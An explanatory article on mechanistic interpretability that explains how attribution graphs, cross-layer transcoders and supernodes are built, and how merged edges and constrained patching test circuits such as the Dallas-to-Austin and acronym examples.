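# Supernodes and cross-prompt circuits: grouping traced features and testing whether a mechanism is general

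## Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs through its internal computations. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts inside the network that together produce some piece of its behaviour. An attribution graph maps such a circuit in a language model for one output on one prompt. It links the words of the prompt to the output through the parts of the model that contributed to it. To make the graph readable, researchers merge related parts into groups called supernodes. To test it, they strengthen or suppress those groups inside the model on the same prompt and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. A graph of one prompt cannot show whether the same circuit operates on other prompts.

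Two companion papers from the AI company Anthropic gave the method its present form in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. The second paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would reason that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might take the same two steps, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

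### Neurons and features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it maintains a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within each position using many simple units called neurons, each of which computes a single number called its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

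Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each activates on many unrelated concepts, which makes them poor parts for a circuit diagram. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), a paper on an open-source library for building attribution graphs, adds that neurons often have non-zero activations, which makes it hard to say when one is really "on".

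Researchers therefore train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept that a person can name. To name a feature, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens whose logits it most raises or lowers. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports features for "accountant" in the open model Qwen-3 14B that were active on "Someone who handles financial records is", before the model had produced either "an" or "accountant". Ameisen and colleagues warn that human descriptions of features are typically much too coarse to account for their exact patterns of activation.

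### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The sparse autoencoder, an older tool for finding features, is a network that reconstructs its input activations from features. It captures what the model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. Many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a feature before an MLP layer and a feature after it, so the strength of the connection between the two features varies with the input.

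*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the limits of an experiment on one input with an example about Polish surnames. Such an experiment might show that an early feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature. It would not show whether English surnames also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without having that effect.

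Their remedy was the transcoder, a sparse network that takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. With x as the MLP's input, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which the transcoder multiplies by the activation and adds to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features at zero. In a blind comparison on the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Changing the training target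 therefore did not visibly reduce interpretability, at least in a sample of that size.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of layers 1 to ℓ. A CLT gives shorter chains of features than per-layer transcoders do, because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

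This convenience carries the risk that the CLT produces the right output through the wrong mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn, but the CLT graph does not show this. If the original model's features also interact this way, the CLT graph leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

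### The local replacement model

Substituting transcoder features for all of a model's MLP layers produces a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. Small reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer, so even with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts.

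To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the discrepancy by hand:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one. They also record its normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale. The new model uses these recorded values as constants.
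2. At every layer and position they compute the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant error term.

The result is the local replacement model, which reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. It is called "local" because the constants would be wrong on any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The two models may still compute the answer differently on this prompt, so researchers have to test that separately by perturbing features.

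Freezing also makes the connections between features linear. A transformer's nonlinear steps are its MLP neurons, attention patterns and normalization. Transcoder features replace the neurons, and freezing holds the attention patterns and normalization constant. One feature's output then affects a later feature's input only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to every later feature. The only remaining nonlinearity is within each feature, which stays at zero unless its total input, the pre-activation, exceeds a threshold.

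### The edge rule

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the output logits. An edge from a source s to a target t represents the direct effect of s on t, with no other feature in between. For a source feature,

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the amount by which one unit of that activation raises the target's pre-activation. To obtain w, one multiplies the decoder vectors of s by the encoder vector of t along every linear route that joins them, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, and sums the results. A target's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation.

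Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature at the last token of the Dallas prompt has three inputs:

| Source node | a_s | w(s→t) | A(s→t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "say a capital" feature at the last token | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error node | none | none | 0.2 |

The pre-activation is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.5. If the threshold is 1.0, the feature is active, and "Texas" accounts for 60% of its input in the graph.

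On another prompt, the activations a_s would differ, and part of w may differ too. The "say a capital" feature sits at the same position as its target. If the connection runs only along the residual stream, its weight of 0.4 depends only on trained vectors, apart from the normalization scale. Dunefsky and colleagues had already split such attributions into an input-dependent activation and an input-independent weight. The "Texas" feature sits at an earlier position, so its effect has to pass through an attention head. Its weight of 0.5 might be an attention value of 0.25 times a fixed factor of 2.0. If the attention value is 0.5 on another prompt, w becomes 1.0 and the edge doubles to 3.0 with no change in the feature's activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "virtual weight" for the whole of w, but only the residual-stream part can stay the same across prompts.

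The frozen constants limit what a graph can explain. The graph includes the information that attention carried from one token to another, but omits why attention went there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the output "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which an attention head finds "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

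Error nodes also limit what the graphs can explain, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones and no interpretation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

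### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before they read it. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. It then measures a node's influence by adding up the strengths of all paths from that node to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over all paths is M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. These thresholds are conventions; *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 80% and 95%.

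Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default threshold produced a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from something other than errors and pruned nodes. A looser threshold raised the score to 0.87 and the number of nodes to 236. Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

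### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found both a chain of intermediate steps and a shortcut that does not rely on them, the two mechanisms they had considered. In the chain, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".

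The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the original model also uses an intermediate "Texas" step on this prompt, though it does not establish how much of the answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut. In a later multi-laboratory review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report both an intermediate step and a shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model, on a reworded version of the prompt.

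Attribution graphs can also use raw MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a chat-formatted version of the Dallas question this way in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their procedure selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups matching the categories of Lindsey and colleagues. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top prediction, but steering the sixth, a general "state" group, did not. Using neurons avoids a transcoder's reconstruction error and the need to train an extra network.

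Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly inferior to transcoder features, but they selected neurons only by size of activation, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by estimated effect on the output. A more recent paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), also weakens the case against neurons. It examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that roughly half of the features active in late layers closely match a single neuron. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, but over a broader range of activations they were more polysemantic. They also almost never picked out specific two-word phrases, while transcoder features did so for about three quarters of the phrases tested. Transcoders therefore retain an advantage for fine-grained concepts and for early layers.

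With either kind of node, the graph is too large to read directly. Arora and colleagues reduced 257 neurons to 23 by hand for a one-sentence question, and they list the difficulty of interpreting so many neurons as a limitation of their method. Each graph also applies to only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Similarly, the Dallas graph does not show whether the model would use "California" as an intermediate step if the prompt named Oakland instead.

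## What a supernode is and why features are merged

A supernode is a set of nodes in an attribution graph that researchers treat as one unit because the nodes play a similar role in the analysis. The "Dallas" and "capital" groups that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed in Claude 3.5 Haiku were supernodes. Merging nodes turns a graph of hundreds of nodes into a diagram of perhaps a dozen boxes. It also affects comparisons between prompts, because whether a model appears to handle Oakland the way it handles Dallas depends partly on which features a researcher counts as "Texas" and which as "California".

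### Definition and criteria

A feature node is a feature paired with a token position at which it is active. A feature active at two positions gives two nodes, which researchers may put in the same supernode or in different ones.

No formula picks out the members. Ameisen and colleagues choose them to suit the claim they are making about the mechanism, and they look for one of three kinds of similarity:

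- The features are active in similar contexts.
- The features have similar embedding or logit effects, meaning that the same input tokens drive them or that they raise and lower the same output tokens.
- The features have similar edges, so that they receive input from the same nodes or affect the same later nodes.

Features can be alike in one respect and different in another. For example, two features might both raise the logit for "Austin", one in texts about music festivals and the other in texts about state government. A researcher would merge them to explain how the model produces the word, but keep them apart to explain how it identifies the topic.

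Ameisen and colleagues also generally want a supernode's members to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. If one member inhibited another, suppressing the first would strengthen the second, and the group would not behave as a unit. If their effects on a later node had opposite signs, merging them could cancel those effects. For example, if one member added 1.5 to a later feature's pre-activation and another subtracted 1.4 (invented numbers), the merged edge would be 0.1, and the diagram would show almost no connection instead of two strong ones.

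The first condition cannot hold for every pair of members. A feature influences only features in later layers, so two members in the same layer have no edge between them.

### The "Digital" group

In the standard example, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the token "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial "D" matters for the acronym. The three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one "Digital" supernode.

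The rest of the diagram consists of similar boxes. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A", and these feed "say DAG". The "say D_" box contains six features and the "say _A" box only one, but a reader of the simplified diagram would not notice this difference.

The same merge could be a mistake on another prompt. If the model had to give the opposite of "digital", the word's meaning would matter rather than its first letter, so a feature for digital electronics and one for digital marketing might have different effects. If the prompt were a program with separate variables named "Digital" and "digital", the features for the two spellings would lead to different outputs. In either case, merging the features would hide a distinction that affects the answer. The "Digital" group is therefore part of the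 explanation of one graph, and its usefulness there isn't evidence that the model treats the three features as a unit on other prompts.

### Why one concept has many features

Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in a single graph. They suggest several possible causes without settling on one, and their results show two processes that contribute.

One reason to merge features is feature splitting, in which several narrower features divide up one broad concept. It happens because researchers train the dictionary, a transcoder's or autoencoder's full set of features, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Suppose a model is about to write "during" in a historical text. A small dictionary might describe this with two active features, one for saying "during" and one for historical texts. A larger dictionary has room for a single feature that covers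 saying "during" in historical texts, which lowers the penalty. When this happens for many kinds of text, narrow features replace the general one.

The post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that some features in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary carry information that a smaller one missed, while others only give a sparser description of information the smaller one already contained.

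To see how far splitting goes, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found no general "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all twelve. They repeated the test with CLTs of five sizes. In the smallest, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

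The model stayed the same and only the dictionary changed, so at least part of the splitting comes from the dictionary. The model also computes the logit for "during" with one fixed vector, so all features that directly raise this logit must share a component, whatever their labels. This is a reason to group them. However, the test covers only one word, and it records whether a feature is active but not how much it contributes to the output.

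Splitting can lead to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The general feature does not activate on "New York" because a dedicated New York feature already carries the information that New York is an American city. A supernode for American cities therefore has to include the New York feature on prompts that mention New York, although that feature's label is narrower.

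The other process is amplification across layers, which produced the chain of seven Copenhagen features. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially in size from layer to layer, and normalization divides by that size. Information that an early layer wrote would therefore become relatively weaker unless later layers wrote it again. With per-layer transcoders, a researcher has to recognise the seven features as one repeated signal and merge them. If one link is missing from the graph, the researcher may be unable to trace the signal further back. A CLT avoids both problems by collapsing the chain. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

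Similar features also recur from layer to layer in ordinary sparse autoencoders. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) calls them "pass-through" features, which are highly correlated with features in a neighbouring layer and similar to them in meaning. It also found "new" features with no counterpart in the previous layer, some of which appeared to combine earlier features through a logical AND or OR. Merging features along a chain is therefore reasonable only after checking that the later ones repeat the earlier ones.

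Features from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) still need grouping. A CLT can reduce repetition across layers, but it splits a concept into separate features for different contexts. The three "Digital" features came from a CLT, as did the "during" features.

### Grouping by hand

Tools for grouping became public in May 2025 with the release described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). They consist of a library, circuit-tracer, and an interactive interface on Neuronpedia, a website for examining the features of open models. A user of Hanna and colleagues' library builds a supernode in four steps:

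1. The user prunes the graph and clicks on a node. The interface shows the node's strongest inputs and outputs, together with the texts and output tokens that researchers use to name a feature.
2. The user writes a label for the feature on the basis of this evidence.
3. The user pins the node by holding Ctrl or Cmd and clicking, which adds it to a separate pane for the selected part of the graph.
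4. The user holds down the G key, clicks on the nodes that belong together, and names the resulting group. Holding G and clicking the "x" beside a group dissolves it.

Neuronpedia also provides feature descriptions written by a language model. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) added the option to steer a whole supernode from the same interface.

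The web address of a saved graph records every pinned node by layer, feature number and position, together with the groups and their names. This makes it possible to see exactly what a published box contains. In their Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues pinned 26 nodes and merged 19 of them into five supernodes:

| Supernode | Token | Members | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | capital | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
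| "state" | state | 2 | 0, 6 |
| "Texas" | Dallas | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| "preposition followed by place name" | is | 2 | 18, 19 |
| "capital cities / say a capital city" | is | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

With the seven ungrouped nodes, the diagram has 12 items. The six "Texas" features sit at a single token in six different layers, the pattern amplification would produce, though some may represent different aspects of Texas. A graph for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" has a larger group, a supernode for Spanish or non-English text with 13 members, four of them in layer 24. Those four cannot promote one another because they are in the same layer, so the group only partly meets the first condition.

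Hanna and colleagues call feature annotation and supernode creation "highly manual processes", and *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a paper for ICML 2026, calls the grouping step "time-intensive" in its abstract.

### Hard cases

The definition of a supernode allows features that are also active on unrelated concepts. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues formed a supernode for the name from features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features. One of the polysemantic features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They include such a feature if it shares a facet relevant to the prompt.

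The rule is sensible for this prompt, because "synergy" does not occur in it and the feature's other meaning has no bearing on the answer. But the label "Michael Jordan" describes what the group does here and would mislead anyone who looked for the same features elsewhere. On a prompt about Michael Phelps, the features for "Michael" could be active without the feature for the full name. The diagram also uses one box for several stages of processing, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a complex set of mechanisms that adds information about Jordan at that token.

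It is harder to distinguish a concept from the instruction to say it. A "Texas" feature represents the state, whereas a "say Texas" feature raises the logit for the word. Grouping by topic would merge the two and hide how they compete on the Dallas prompt, where "Texas" features help to produce "Austin" but "say Texas" features favour the competing answer "Texas". This competition occurs in Gemma-2 2B. On a reworded Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues measured a probability of 44% for "Austin" and 4% for "Texas". When Lin suppressed the "capital" supernode, the model answered "Texas".

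Features that respond to particular input tokens are common in early layers, and features that promote particular output tokens are common in late ones, but the distinction is less clear in the middle layers. Hanna and colleagues' label "capital cities / say a capital city" covers both roles, and the group's features span layers 7 to 21. The group is adequate to support the claim that the model's computation is leading towards the name of a capital, but not a claim about the layer at which representing capitals turns into promoting the name of one.

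The same feature may also need different treatment at different positions. In the Dallas graph, one layer-20 feature is active on both "Dallas" and "is". Hanna and colleagues put the first occurrence in the "Texas" group and left the second on its own. In the Spanish graph, however, they put both occurrences of a layer-21 feature, on "Jordan" and "al", in the "basketball" group. The definition permits either choice because it applies to nodes. But the diagrams look more alike than they are, because a box in one represents activity at one token while a box in the other represents activity at two.

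The members of a supernode should all affect a given target with the same sign, though each member can raise one output and lower another. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the basketball features have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football", and they belong together as long as their signs match on each logit. If two features have the same sign of effect on one target but opposite signs on another, the researcher has to split the group or limit the claim to the first target. Even the sign of a single feature's influence can be ambiguous, since Ameisen and colleagues report that features often affect one another along several paths of different signs.

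### Subjectivity and lost information

Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced supernodes, call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". They concede that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

Merging features hides differences between them, such as the capitalisation of "Digital". It also hides their order, since a supernode with members in layers 4 to 20 does not show which feature came first. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that more information is lost in areas less exact than arithmetic. Broad categories such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" probably combine features with specialised roles at different depths. Mistaken labels make this worse. Even with addition, where researchers can check a feature on every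 possible input, they at first labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it actually represented the digits 6 and 9.

A more serious concern is that researchers form the groups after seeing the prompt and the answer. Someone who expects a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin will look for "Texas" features and is likely to find some. Steering a supernode tests whether the group has the predicted effect, but it is a weak test of which features belong in the group. If three of the six "Texas" features caused most of the effect, steering either those three or all six could produce the predicted result.

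Ameisen and colleagues merge features because the concepts of interest are typically spread over several of them, so they regard each feature as only a partial contributor to some component of the mechanism. A diagram with one "Digital" feature would understate the word's influence, while a diagram with three separate "Digital" features would make one step in forming the acronym look like three. They also tried clustering features by decoder vectors or by the graph's connections instead of relying on their own judgement, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

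This defence is convincing for diagrams like the acronym one, where the members have the same targets and a reader can inspect them. It is weaker for broad categories with many members, where the explanation depends more on the label and few readers will examine every feature.

### Building hierarchy into the dictionary

Supernodes would matter less if the dictionary contained concepts at several levels of generality. The simplest change is a smaller dictionary, which splits concepts less but also captures less of the model's computation. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* offers a compromise for sparse autoencoders that keeps the small dictionary and adds only the larger one's features that carry new information.

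Ameisen and colleagues call existing dictionaries "flat" and expect that hierarchical ones will be necessary. They mention two candidates, Matryoshka SAEs and meta-SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. During training, each dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activations without the features outside it, so the innermost features stay general and the outer ones capture the details. A meta-SAE is a second autoencoder that breaks a finished dictionary's decoder vectors into shared parts, so several narrow "during" features might turn out to share a "say 'during'" component.

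The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE, which would replace supernodes, have a known weakness. *Feature hedging* describes how a dictionary that is too narrow to represent all of a model's features mixes parts of the missing features into correlated features that it does include. This happens because it reduces the reconstruction error. The inner levels are narrow by design, so their general features are especially likely to be impure. The post proposes a different training loss that solves the problem in toy models but fails when the correlations are too strong or too numerous.

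*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports cases in which feature splitting prevented the dictionary from finding the direction that mattered for the model's later computation. Merging narrow features after training can approximate such a direction only if the researcher finds the right ones and together they cover it.

A fixed hierarchy would also have trouble with the "Digital" example. A dictionary might place "digital" under a general technology feature, which would help on a prompt about electronics, but the acronym requires grouping it by first letter, with "dog" and "December". A tree with one parent for each feature cannot represent both groupings. Choosing supernodes separately for each prompt lets a researcher use the grouping that fits.

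So far, hierarchical dictionaries have not replaced grouping in practice. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed new sparse decompositions, including a hierarchical one, as candidates for testing in circuit-tracer. In 2026, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* still treated grouping features into supernodes as a required step of circuit tracing and aimed to automate it.

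## Connections between supernodes and how they are tested

An attribution graph has edges only between individual nodes, so a diagram of supernodes needs a rule for drawing arrows between groups. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each arrow from the edges between the groups' members. They then test the diagram by steering whole groups in the original model.

### The formula for a merged edge

The edge from a source supernode s to a target supernode t is a weighted average over the members of t:

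edge(s → t) = Σₙ f(n) · [Σₘ A′(m → n)] / Σₙ f(n)

Here n runs over the members of t, and m over the members of s. A′(m → n) is the normalized edge from m to n, so the inner sum is the share of n's input that comes from s. The paper calls the weight f(n) "frac_external", which probably means the share of n's input that comes from outside its own supernode. The paper's closest definition of A′ is the pruning algorithm's matrix of absolute, rescaled edges, in which each node's inputs sum to 1.

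Suppose that t has two members. The earlier one receives all its input from outside the group, including 0.2 from s. The later one receives half its input from s and half from the earlier member.

| Member of t | Share of input from s | External share f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Earlier member | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The merged edge is (0.25 + 0.20) / (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.30, whereas a plain mean would be 0.35.

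The weighting matters most for chains of features that repeat the same signal. In an idealised version of the seven Copenhagen features, the token "Copenhagen" drives only the first feature, and each later feature just repeats the one before it. A plain mean would put the edge from the token to the group at 1/7, or 0.14, although all of the group's outside input comes from that token. The formula gives the six later features a weight of zero, so the edge is 1.0.

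In less extreme cases, the merged edges into a group add up to less than 1, because A′ still includes the input that members give one another. In the two-member example, the edges from outside the group add up to 0.83.

The formula also sums over the members of the source group but averages over the members of the target group. Having many members therefore tends to strengthen a group's outgoing edges but not its incoming ones.

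### What a merged edge hides

If A′ contains absolute values, the merged graph loses the signs of the original edges. For example, edges of 1.5 and −1.4 nearly cancel, but their absolute values add up to 2.9. This suggests a strong connection even though the group as a whole has almost no effect.

A reader therefore needs the signed edges as well as the formula. If the merged edges on the Michael Jordan prompt had no signs, for example, a reader could not tell the basketball features' support for "basketball" from their suppression of "football".

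Grouping features with similar inputs does not prevent the problem. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a method for forming supernodes automatically, reports that features with similar input attributions often make opposing contributions to the output.

A merged edge also doesn't show how evenly the members share a connection. The 0.30 in the example came from members with shares of 0.5 and 0.2, but two members with shares of 0.3 each would give the same result. The edge doesn't show the absolute size of an effect either. An edge of 0.30 might represent a contribution of 0.3 to a weakly active feature or 30 to a strongly active one.

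Merging can make the order of computation ambiguous. In the original graph, every edge between features runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so no path can return to its starting point. But a supernode that spans several layers can both precede and follow another. In Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph, for example, the "preposition followed by place name" features sit in layers between those of the "capital cities / say a capital city" features at the same token. Edges between these groups can therefore run in both directions, and a single arrow would omit one direction.

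### Constrained patching

Drawing an arrow from "Digital" to "say D_" amounts to a prediction that suppressing the "Digital" features will weaken the "say D_" features. Ameisen and colleagues test such predictions in the original model by a procedure that they call constrained patching:

1. They run the model on the prompt without changes, recording its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the activation of every feature.
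2. They choose a supernode and a steering factor M, and multiply the activation of each member by M. A factor of 0 removes the features, and a factor of −1 sets each activation to the opposite of its original value.
3. They choose a range of layers. At each layer in the range, they replace the members' original contribution to the MLP output with the modified one. For a member with activation a and decoder vector d for that layer, the MLP output changes by (M − 1) · a · d.
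4. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at these modified values and run the rest of the model forward from the last layer of the range. The later MLP layers compute their outputs as usual, but the attention patterns stay at their recorded values.
5. They measure the total activation of every other supernode as a fraction of its original value, along with the change in the logits.

The procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and a simpler intervention could apply its effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 contributes 1.0 to the MLP output of layer 2 and 0.8 to that of layer 3 (invented numbers), and that in the original model the contribution at layer 3 results from the one at layer 2. Subtracting 1.0 at layer 2 would already remove the 0.8 at layer 3. Subtracting another 0.8 there would push the output below its level without the feature.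 Over many layers, the excess could become large.

Constrained patching avoids this error, but it cannot measure a feature's entire effect. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5 and the intervention changes a feature in layer 3, the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of the change's effect. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output in the model, so there would be no response to test.

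Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond to the intervention. This captures the effects that constrained patching overwrites, but it requires repeated encoding and decoding, and the errors from each round feed into the next. The researchers prefer constrained patching for testing a graph because it isolates the connection being tested by limiting indirect effects.

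### Suppressing groups in the acronym circuit

Ameisen and colleagues applied constrained patching to the acronym prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", steering one supernode at a time with a factor of −1. Suppressing "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" weakened the features for that word's initial letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" group, which promotes the first two letters of the answer. These results match the diagram, in which the words contribute their letters along separate paths that later join.

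The same factor had only a minor effect on the output when they applied it to "say _A", but increasing the strength to −5 produced a visible effect. They attribute the difference to "say _A" containing one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and to "say _A" affecting the output indirectly, through the "say DA_" group.

The factors can be misleading because the intervention depends on M − 1 rather than on M. Steering at −1 changes a feature's contribution by −2 times its original value, and steering at −5 changes it by −6 times, which is three times as much, not five. If all the features had equal activations and equally strong connections, suppressing the one feature in "say _A" at −5 would still cause only half as much total change as suppressing the six features of "say D_" at −1. So a group's need for a larger factor is not evidence that its role in the circuit is doubtful.

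Another difficulty is that negative steering puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, because feature activations are never negative in normal operation. A factor of −5 takes the model further from normal operation than a factor of −1. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc". They often had to use negative multiples because setting the features to zero did not meaningfully change the prediction. They suspect that the features play the expected roles but that the interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. One would expect this if features outside the group, or the parts of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, carry some of the same information.

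The acronym graph also predicts where in the model an intervention should work. The "Analytics" features influence the output mostly through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" groups, which lie in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature from layer 1 to an end layer that they varied. They expected the effect on the output to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range included more of these groups, because constrained patching prevents groups inside the range from passing the change on. This test is more demanding than checking whether the output falls, because the effect must also vary with depth as predicted.

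Steering can also distinguish parallel paths from a single chain. For the Michael Jordan prompt, the diagram has one path from the name to "basketball" and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports in general. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group. If one group affected the logit mainly through the other, suppressing the earlier group should have weakened the later one much more. The same kind of experiment separated the paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit.

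### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Some successful predictions in these experiments are not evidence for the graph. Like the graph, constrained patching holds the attention patterns fixed, and it changes the source's contribution by a known amount. If the patched range extends to the layer where the target reads its input, the result of intervening on a direct connection follows almost entirely from the arithmetic that produced the edge.

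In the invented numbers for the Dallas prompt, for example, the "Texas" feature contributed 1.5 to the "say Austin" feature, which had a pre-activation of 2.5 and a threshold of 1.0. Multiplying the "Texas" feature by −1 changes its contribution to −1.5. This lowers the pre-activation of "say Austin" to −0.5, which is below the threshold, so that feature switches off. A researcher can calculate this from the graph before running the experiment.

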